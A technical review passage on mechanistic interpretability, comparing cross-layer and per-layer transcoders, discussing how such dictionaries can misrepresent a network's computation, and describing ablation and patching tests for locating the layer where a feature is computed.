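The researchers checked whether the latents for verb lists were specific to the licence. The latents fired at the expected position in 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of present-tense verbs, and did not fire in any of 20 control prompts. Steering against two of the latents, at layers 22 and 25, changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling". On an invented licence with different wording, the same intervention shifted the predictions towards forms such as "publishing" and "printing".

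They found no counterpart to these latents in the CLT. Its graph also has a latent that promotes "sell", and another that fires on exactly the commas in this list of verbs, but both get most of their input from latents at layers 0 and 1. Those early latents either identify individual tokens or fire on almost everything. A researcher with only the CLT graph would conclude that the model looks up the next word from the preceding ones, without using general grammar.

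The steering results are the strongest part of this comparison, because they come from the network itself. Changing activity along these directions changed the verb's form, even in a text the model could not have memorised. A CLT might reasonably absorb the feature for verb lists into a latent for the MIT licence if the feature occurred only there, but it occurs in many other contexts. Steering doesn't show where the network computed the feature, however, because the latents at layers 22 and 25 may detect and amplify something that an earlier layer wrote.

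### Does the missing step matter?

The table of four latents shows that a single hidden layer can compute the toy model's function, so the CLT's solution could be seen as another correct description of that function. Lange and colleagues reply that the network uses two steps, and that a CLT should show how the network solves the task, which perfect reconstruction doesn't guarantee. For example, if a tool represents both working through a sum and recalling a memorised answer as a lookup, it can't show which one the model does.

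By a more demanding standard, an unfaithful circuit is a problem only to the extent that it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs. The hand-built shortcut gives a wrong prediction for $a = 2$, $b = -1$ and $c = d = 1$, a combination outside the 16 training inputs. The network gives $e = 2$ and therefore $i = 1$, but all four latents in the table stay at zero, so the shortcut predicts $i = 0$. A transcoder that copied the neurons exactly would still be correct. Lange and colleagues have not reported testing their trained CLT in this way.

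They agree that a faithful replacement should usually behave like the original on new data, but they consider faithfulness a stronger requirement. Two models could multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by long multiplication. No input would reveal the difference, but intervening on the intermediate results could. Testing on new inputs is therefore a good way to expose a false circuit, but a circuit that passes may still be wrong.

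In a related test, Ameisen and colleagues applied the same perturbations to the activations of their 18-layer model and its local replacement model, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Larger CLTs showed signs of being slightly less faithful in the direction of the effects, and they did worse on magnitude. This fits the shortcut hypothesis, because larger dictionaries have more room for lookup tables. But Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the magnitude errors arise because the local replacement model holds the normalisation denominators fixed, while the original model recalculates them after a perturbation.

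The CLT in the licence example may simply have failed to learn one latent. Lange and colleagues accept that description but argue that the omission is systematic, since the training loss rewards CLTs for leaving out features of the middle layers. One example can't establish this. Even SAEs that differ only in their random seed learn partly different latents, so any particular latent may be missing for reasons unrelated to cross-layer decoders. To measure a systematic effect, one could train several CLTs and PLTs with matched data and sparsity and count how many steerable intermediate features each type lacks.

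The CLT may instead be right. Lange and colleagues concede that Gemma 2 2B might recite the licence through a shallow lookup, in which case the intermediate structure would be an artifact of the PLTs. The steering results make this less likely for the latents that detect verb lists, but they don't confirm the rest of the PLT graph.

### Unfaithful transcoders within one layer

A transcoder doesn't need cross-layer decoders to misrepresent a computation. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrated this with a one-layer model that takes the absolute value of each input. He describes the note as very preliminary. The model needs two neurons for each dimension:

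$$y_j = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_j) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_j).$$

Most inputs in the training data are zero, and the rest are random numbers between −1 and 1. On such data, a transcoder with a tanh sparsity penalty easily recovers the right latents, one for each sign of each dimension.

Olah then replaced some of the training examples with copies of a single point $p$, which is 1 in the first three dimensions and 0 in all others. When $p$ made up 5 per cent of the data, the transcoder learned a latent that contributes

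$$p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\beta\, p \cdot x - b),$$

where $\beta$ and $b$ are constants. It detects the repeated point and produces the answer for that point in one go. The latents for the first three dimensions changed direction slightly so that they no longer fire on $p$. The original model treats $p$ like any other input, so the transcoder had memorised something that the model had not.

Such a latent would create false edges in an attribution graph. On $p$, each output of the real model depends only on its own input, but the memorising latent makes each of the transcoder's first three outputs depend on all three inputs.

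The incentive closely resembles the one for CLTs. On $p$, the correct solution activates three latents, and the memorised one activates a single latent. If the penalty is on decoder length, three latents with vectors of length 1 have a total penalty of 3, while one latent that writes all three directions has a penalty of $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.7$. A CLT's penalty falls by the same amount when the three directions belong to the MLP outputs of different layers. Olah found that memorisation depended on the product of the amount of repetition and the strength of the sparsity pressure.

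A per-layer transcoder (PLT) has to predict each MLP's output from that MLP's actual input with a single nonlinearity, which limits how far its mechanism can diverge from the model's within a layer. Olah compares this to forcing two sorting algorithms to have the same memory contents after every step, which would probably make them the same algorithm. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is less constrained, because it can use a single nonlinearity at layer 0 to predict what the network produces after many nonlinearities.

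Olah's result also suggests a different explanation for the CLT's account of the MIT licence. The licence is one of the most frequently repeated texts on the internet, so it may appear many times in a transcoder's web training data, much as $p$ did in the training data for Olah's transcoder. The CLT could therefore have memorised the licence even if Gemma 2 2B has not, and could have done so even without decoders that span several layers. Training CLTs and PLTs on the same data, once with copies of the licence and once without, would help to separate the effect of repetition from that of cross-layer decoders. If the CLT had latents for verb lists only when trained without the copies, repetition would be the more likely cause.

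## Designs and interventions that recover the layer

A cross-layer latent can merge or skip steps partly because it can read from or write to many layers. Researchers have proposed several ways to limit this during training. None of them guarantees that a latent's layer is the one where the network computes the feature, so a claim about where a particular feature is computed still needs an intervention on the network itself.

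### Restricting what a latent reads and writes

The simplest restriction is an encoder that reads only one layer, as in the weakly causal crosscoder. A latent's activation then can't depend on anything the network computes after that layer, and the layer becomes a candidate for the feature's origin. If a feature is in the residual stream from layer 5 onwards, one latent that reads layer 5 can reconstruct it at every later layer. A latent that reads layer 8 can't reconstruct it at layers 5 to 7, so the dictionary would need a second latent. Training should therefore favour the earliest layer from which an encoder can detect the feature.

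The drawback is the three- to fourfold lag in dictionary size that Lindsey and colleagues found. Most of the training compute for causal crosscoders goes to the decoders, and specialised code that skips inactive latents would reduce it, possibly to less than separate SAEs require. Lindsey and colleagues consider the design promising for circuit analysis, but they regard the validation of such analyses as an open question.

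A latent that reads only one layer can still skip a step, as the CLT's layer-0 latents did in the XOR network. Lange and colleagues therefore suggest restricting the decoders as well, so that each latent writes only to the next few layers. In a model with 80 layers, a five-layer window would need about 400 decoder matrices instead of 3,240. A latent that reads layer 20 could write no further than layer 24, so its encoder would be at most four layers from any MLP output it helps predict.

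A window would rule out direct shortcuts from layer 0 to layer 25, but not shortcuts between neighbouring layers. The XOR shortcut spans two layers, so any window wider than one layer would allow it. Some duplicates would also return, because if 20 successive MLPs amplify a feature, a CLT with a five-layer window needs at least four latents to cover them.

Lange and colleagues have not tested windowed CLTs. The nearest evidence comes from Lindsey and colleagues' windowed crosscoders, in which the window limited the encoder as well as the decoder. Loss fell steadily as the window widened, so no size stood out as best. A windowed crosscoder did about as well as a smaller unrestricted one trained with the same compute. But the loss measures only reconstruction and sparsity, so someone who wants to locate features might accept a higher loss and choose the window by how many layers of uncertainty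 they can tolerate.

Ameisen and colleagues also suggest, but have not tried, having the dictionary learn one set of linear maps from layer to layer for all latents, so that a latent no longer needs its own decoder vector for every later layer. They suggest this to save compute, but it might also make shortcuts harder. A latent for "Copenhagen" could not learn its own decoder vector for "Denmark" at layer 9. The shared map would have to turn the "Copenhagen" direction into the "Denmark" direction, and it would do so for every latent that writes along the "Copenhagen" direction.

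### Changing the penalty

Lange and colleagues think the most promising remedy for decoder vectors that add too little to the penalty is to penalize the sum of their lengths instead of the length of the concatenated vector.

They had not trained a CLT this way, but another researcher tried it on Qwen 3 models and reported informally that the spread of L0 across layers hardly changed. The decoder norms also varied more widely, which made it harder to choose the constant $c$ inside the tanh.

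The tanh itself may explain the disappointing result. These are the penalties for ten decoder vectors of length 1, with an activation of 1 and without the overall factor $\lambda$:

| Arrangement | $c = 1$ | $c = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| One latent, tanh of the joined length | 1.0 | 0.16 |
| One latent, tanh of the summed lengths | 1.0 | 0.46 |
| One latent, a separate tanh for each layer | 7.6 | 0.50 |
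| Ten latents with one decoder vector each | 7.6 | 0.50 |

When $c$ is 1, the tanh has already levelled off, so summing the lengths inside it makes no practical difference. Summing them removes most of the advantage of a long latent only when $c$ is small. A separate tanh for each layer would remove the advantage for any $c$. The Qwen 3 trial therefore doesn't rule out the general approach, although nobody seems to have tested it with separate tanhs.

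L0 is also an imperfect measure of success, because a CLT that merges only duplicates will have uneven L0 too. Another proposal from Lange and colleagues, to penalise uneven L0 directly, has the same problem and is also untested. They warn that the penalty could force latents onto layers that compute very little. A CLT might also satisfy the penalty by activating uninformative latents at late layers while its early latents still make the predictions.

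*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tests a penalty with a different purpose. It calculates how much each crosscoder latent contributes to the input of each MLP neuron, then penalises every contribution except the largest. On a language model with 33 million parameters, the largest contribution's average share rose from 30 to 60 per cent with almost no increase in reconstruction loss. Raising it to 92 per cent increased the loss by about a quarter.

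Such a crosscoder makes it easier to identify which latent drives a given layer's neurons. But its encoder still reads every layer, and each latent still has one activation per token. The penalty may even encourage wrongly merging an intermediate feature and its successor into one latent when both feed the same neuron, because the merger concentrates the neuron's input and lowers the penalty.

### A second dictionary, or none

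Training PLTs alongside a CLT requires no new method and adds relatively few decoders. Where the two disagree, the PLTs provide specific candidates to test. Lange and colleagues found their verb-list latents this way, then steered them in Gemma 2 2B. They also recommend looking for layers where the CLT has no active latents but the layer's neurons are clearly active. If ablating those neurons changes the output, the CLT has probably left out a step.

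Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) can't serve as the ground truth for a feature's layer, since Olah's toy transcoder memorised an input within a single layer. The model's own neurons avoid this problem because each belongs to one MLP and no training process has merged it with anything, so its layer is known.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* examines how far neurons can replace learned latents. It keeps only the most active neurons on each token, usually around 50, and treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units. On Gemma 3 4B, this replacement alone reproduced the model's predictions badly. With a learned linear map added to correct the MLP output, the predictions were closer to the original model's than those from transcoders. The transcoders still reconstructed the MLP outputs more accurately, which suggests that some of what they reconstruct has little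 effect on the model's behaviour.

Many transcoder latents were also near copies of neurons. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, these latents made up more than half of all latent activations. They also explained nearly all of the transcoder's agreement with the real MLP's response to small input changes. At one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the agreement was about 0.3 for both the full transcoder and the neuron-like latents alone, but 0.05 for the remaining latents. A close match with a neuron is therefore useful evidence that a latent reflects something the layer itself does.

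For example, earlier researchers had traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in the MLP of layer 18. The comparison found transcoder latents that matched these neurons, and removing those latents' contributions reduced accuracy on additions from 94.3 to 30.6 per cent. The evidence about the layer, the units and the causal effect is therefore consistent.

Most features aren't represented by a single neuron. In a test with 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder latent activated most strongly on the target phrase in 75.6 per cent of cases, while neurons almost never did. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three neurons at layer 22 were active, but none was specific to red. The layer of each neuron is certain, but a researcher still has to decide which neurons together represent the feature. If they are in several layers, it is again unclear where the feature arises,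 though their separate contributions are still visible.

The paper also reports a preliminary result on two open-source CLTs, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Latents with more of their decoder weight at later layers were less similar to any neuron at the layer they read, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. The paper takes this as a sign that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. But a latent for a feature that several layers build jointly also shouldn't closely resemble any single neuron, so the correlation alone isn't enough to tell a false shortcut from cross-layer superposition.

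### Removing a write before the next layer reads it

Lange and colleagues consider an *inter-layer ablation* the cleanest causal test for whether two layers work in parallel. It removes what one layer wrote before the next layer can read it. When each of two layers writes half of a feature, the decoder-norm profile is the same whether the layers work in parallel or the later one relies on the earlier one's output. The ablation distinguishes these two cases.

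The procedure takes two runs. In the first, record how much each layer writes along the feature's direction. In the second, subtract the first layer's write from the residual stream as soon as it appears, and let the next layer run on what remains. If the second layer normally writes $w$ and now writes $w'$, its dependence on the first is

$$D = 1 - \frac{w'}{w}.$$

In the table, both layers write 0.5 in the normal run:

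| What the second layer does | Its write after the removal | $D$ |
|---|---|---|
| Works in parallel with the first | 0.5 | 0 |
| Amplifies what the first wrote | 0 | 1 |
| Half of each | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Compensates for the missing write | 0.8 | −0.6 |

Removing the first layer's write leaves half of the feature if the layers worked in parallel, and none of it if the second amplified the first. But the surviving amount is a good guide only when the two writes are equal. If the first layer writes 0.9 and the second independently writes 0.1, the removal leaves a tenth of the feature, which looks much like amplification. $D$ is still 0, because the second layer's write has not changed.

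A $D$ of 1 is compatible with both amplification and a multi-step circuit such as the XOR network. Lange and colleagues argue that cross-layer superposition should survive the ablation, while a multi-step circuit should break. Their argument holds for layers that work in parallel, but the ablation also breaks an amplification chain, even though merging the chain's latents may be harmless.

Distinguishing amplification from a new computation requires looking at what the second layer writes. Adding the first feature to texts that lack it can help. An amplifier should write more of the same feature, while the later step of a multi-step circuit should write something with a different meaning. If the later step needs several inputs, as in the XOR network, adding only one may have no effect.

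The removal also has to be precise. Deleting the first layer's entire output would remove unrelated features that the second layer may need. Deleting only the component along an estimated direction avoids this, but an estimate that is off by 30 degrees leaves a quarter of the feature in place. The second layer might then amplify the remainder and appear to work partly in parallel with the first. A useful cross-check is to replace the first layer's output with its output on a closely matched text that lacks the feature.

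Normalisation adds a smaller error. If the removed component made up 10 per cent of the stream's squared length and was at right angles to the rest, normalisation would make every other feature about 5 per cent larger in the next sublayer's input. Holding the normalisation denominator at its original value prevents this.

### When later layers respond to the removal

Ablation tests can also go wrong because the network keeps computing after the intervention. Ameisen and colleagues note that components that were initially inactive might correct for a perturbation, dampening its effect. Suppose layer 5 normally writes a feature with strength 1 and layer 12 writes none of it. When we remove layer 5's write, layer 12 compensates by writing 0.7. A measurement at layer 15 would then suggest that layer 5 contributed only 30 per cent of the feature, although it wrote all of it in the normal run.

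Holding the outputs of later layers at their original values removes this compensation, and the feature drops to zero as it should. But freezing later layers also misrepresents those that amplify a feature. For example, layer 5 might write 0.5 and layer 7 might double it by adding another 0.5. If layer 5's contribution is removed while layer 7 is frozen, layer 7 still writes its 0.5 even though it has nothing to amplify. Half of the feature survives, so the two layers look as if they worked in parallel.

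The test is therefore worth running both with later layers free to respond and with them frozen. The first version shows whether the network needs layer 5's write, and the second shows how much of the feature in the original run came directly from layer 5. Comparing each later layer's write in the two versions shows which layers amplify layer 5's write and which compensate for its removal.

Removing a feature can also change where later attention heads attend, and so which features they bring in from other tokens. Ameisen and colleagues keep attention patterns fixed in their perturbation experiments, which makes the results easier to compare with their graphs but excludes any such effect.

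### Steering a latent that writes to many layers

Researchers often test a latent by *steering* it, which means increasing or decreasing its contribution while the network runs. Steering a PLT latent changes one MLP's output. A CLT latent has decoder vectors for many layers, and adding each vector at its own layer can count the same effect more than once.

Suppose a latent has a decoder vector of length 1 at each of two layers, and the second layer writes its vector only because it amplifies what the first layer wrote. Turning the latent on should add 2 in total. If we add the first vector, the second layer writes the other 1 itself, so adding the second vector too brings the total to 3.

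The error grows with more layers. If ten layers each normally write 1, and each responds in proportion to what is already there, adding all ten decoder vectors during the run produces about 29 instead of 10. If the layers worked in parallel, the total would be 10. The amount of double-counting therefore depends on whether the layers respond to earlier writes or work in parallel, which a shared latent does not show.

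Ameisen and colleagues avoid the problem with *constrained patching*. They choose a range of layers and calculate the altered MLP outputs in advance. To multiply a latent's activation $f_s$ by a factor $M$, they set

$$\tilde{m}^{k} = m^{k} + (M-1)\,f_s\,d_s^{\,k}$$

for every layer $k$ in the range, where $m^k$ is the MLP's original output and $d_s^{\,k}$ is the latent's decoder vector for that layer. The network must use these values, so no MLP inside the range can add a response of its own. In the two-layer example, the total is 2. After the last layer in the range, the MLPs compute normally again.

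The last layer of the range determines what the experiment can test. Suppose a latent for "Texas" writes to layers 1 to 5, layer 3 uses it to compute a second feature, and layer 8 uses that feature to produce the answer. If the range ends at layer 5, layer 3 still writes the second feature at its original value, so suppressing "Texas" can't affect the answer through this route. If the range ends at layer 2, layer 3's output can change, but the experiment no longer directly changes the latent's writes at layers 3 to 5. A range covering every layer would fix all the MLP outputs and leave nothing to test.

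A successful intervention may confirm less than it seems to. With attention patterns fixed, a graph's direct edge from one latent to another follows almost automatically from the decoder and encoder vectors. According to Ameisen and colleagues, the effect is guaranteed if the range of layers intervened on ends at the layer the target latent reads from. If a graph claims that A activates B and B activates C, suppressing A will lower B by construction, so only the effect on C is informative.

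The range should therefore be as short as possible when the goal is to find where a feature arises. If a latent writes to layers 5 to 8 and the range covers all four, the experiment imposes all four writes and can't show whether the later ones depend on the first. If the range contains only layer 5, layers 6 to 8 can respond, and the experiment becomes an inter-layer ablation.

Ameisen and colleagues also varied the end of the range for the latents that represent "Analytics" in the acronym prompt. The latents that turn this word into part of "DAG" read from layer 13 and later layers, so the researchers expected the effect on the output to level off before layer 13 and then shrink as the range began to override the layers that use the word. A sweep like this helps find the layers that use a feature, which may be far from the layer that computed it.

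Two of their other choices make sense for showing that an effect exists but not for locating it. First, for each group of latents, they report the range that suppressed the output most. Second, they usually reverse a latent's activation instead of setting it to zero, and in one case they multiply it by −5 to get a clear effect. The network never produces a negative activation for such a latent, so the size of the response doesn't measure how much the network normally relies on the feature.

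An alternative, *iterative patching*, recalculates the latents inside the range after each change. It includes knock-on effects, but the replacement model computes them, and errors build up as the CLT repeatedly encodes and decodes its own output. Using the real MLPs to compute these effects is safer when asking which layer computes a feature.

### How well the graphs predict interventions

Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs more broadly by removing each latent in the graphs for 20 prompts and measuring how much the activations of later latents changed. Each intervention covered the layer the latent reads and the next two. The graph's estimate of one latent's influence on another had a Spearman (rank) correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. Influence also predicted the effect on the model's output better than direct edges or activation strength.

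A correlation of 0.72 makes a CLT graph a reasonable guide to what to test next. But some of the agreement is built in, because constrained patching nearly guarantees direct effects. The comparison uses absolute values, so it doesn't check whether the graph correctly distinguishes activation from suppression. It also doesn't test whether a latent's layer is right. The graph can predict the effect of removing an early latent well even if it omits a middle layer that produced part of that effect.

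A harder test gives the network and the local replacement model the same perturbation and compares the resulting changes. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. At that similarity, the normalised squared error can't be lower than 0.36, whatever the size of the replacement model's change, so most of the measured error of 0.4 came from the direction of the change. The match worsened with depth.

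PLTs did not clearly do better than CLTs. Their cosine similarities were broadly similar, and their squared error was lower one layer after the perturbation, but in the largest PLT models the errors then built up slightly faster. Both kinds of graph are more trustworthy about effects one or two layers away than about effects ten layers away, which is another reason to test one step at a time.

### Checking a claim that layer l computes a feature

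Suppose we want to test the claim that layer 8 computes "names a US state". The steps below start with quick checks that could refute it and leave the more demanding interventions for later.

1. Define the feature without using the latent. Collect tokens that name states and tokens that don't, including ones that would expose a likely precursor, such as cities, rivers and the country of Georgia. If the latent also fires on those, the claim is about a different feature.

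2. Train a linear probe on the residual stream at each layer. If a probe can already separate states from other places at layer 5, the network has computed the feature by then, at least for those tokens. Examine unambiguous and ambiguous names separately, because the layer may differ between them.

3. Measure what each sublayer writes along the feature's direction, using the network's actual attention and MLP outputs. This avoids a dictionary's reconstruction error. If attention wrote the feature, repeat the search at the token it came from.

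4. Remove layer 8's write, once with later layers free to respond and once with them frozen. If the feature survives both times, other layers are supplying it, and the normal run should show which ones.

5. Remove any earlier writes of the feature or its likely precursors one at a time, and see whether layer 8 still makes its own. If layers 6 and 7 also write the feature and none of the three depends on the others, the accurate claim is that layers 6 to 8 compute it together.

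6. Use PLTs or neurons at layer 8 to find out what the layer computed the feature from, then test those inputs in the same way.

The second step resembles a method that *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) applied to concepts such as toxicity and truthfulness. They measured how strongly the residual stream aligned with each concept's direction at every layer, and called the layer where alignment rose most steeply the *belief point*. In Gemma 2 2B, the belief point was layer 22 for toxicity and layer 14 for truthfulness.

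A later layer may amplify a concept that an earlier layer wrote weakly, so the steepest rise does not necessarily mark where the concept originates. It is better to examine every layer with a clear rise, starting with the earliest.

Palit and colleagues also used CLT graphs to find latents that contributed to the toxicity score but not to the predicted next token. Removing them lowered the average score from 102.5 to 41.3 without changing the predicted token on any prompt. In Llama 3.2 1B, the same kind of intervention had almost no effect on the truthfulness score. The toxicity result is good evidence that those latents matter to the concept at layer 22. But the latents can write to many layers, so finding which layer computed the concept would still require steps 3 to 5.
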